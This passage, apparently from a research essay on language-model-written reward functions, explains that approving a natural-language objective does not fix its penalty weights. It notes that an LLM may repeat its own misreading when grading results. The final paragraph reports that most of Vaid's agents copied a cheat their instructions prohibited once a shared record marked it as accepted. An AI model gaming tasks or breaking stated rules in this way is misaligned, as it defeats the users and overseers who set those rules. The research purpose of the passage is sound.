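This may not remove the designer's influence. Researchers can test this by keeping the written objective the same and changing the model, or by keeping the model and changing who writes the objective. If the reward changes, the influence has only moved to the choice of model or the writing of the objective. Su and colleagues accept that different models, or one model with different prompts, may produce substantially different rewards from the same description.

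Their example of an objective that people could easily review is "minimize delivery time while avoiding collisions". Before robots can be trained on it, the model has to turn it into code that weighs collisions against seconds. Suppose a shortcut saves 20 seconds but has a 50% chance of causing a collision. If the code subtracts 1 point per second and 10 per collision, the shortcut gains $20 - 5 = 15$ points on average. If it subtracts 100 per collision, the shortcut loses 30. Both programs fit the objective, so a manager who approved its wording has not approved either collision penalty.

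*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* describes the same gap for language models that carry out people's requests. A prompt is itself a proxy for what the user wants, because it leaves out some of the user's assumptions and the alternatives they had already rejected. An agent can therefore do exactly what the prompt says and still fail the user.

Designers also keep some of their influence. In *GARDEN*, the researchers fixed the learning algorithm and the rule for selecting the final reward, so people still decided what counted as success. Some systems also hand part of that decision to the language model. Su and colleagues describe one, CARD, in which the model evaluates whether the resulting behaviour matches the objective. If the model misinterprets the objective when writing the reward, it may repeat the mistake when evaluating the result.

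Su and colleagues also discuss teams of language models that coordinate in words and need no reward code while they work. Vaid's agents worked this way. Their instructions prohibited the cheat in plain English, but most of them still copied it after the shared record marked it as accepted, while Claude Opus 5.5 obeyed the rule every time. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain the difference in behaviour, but the experiments didn't test this.
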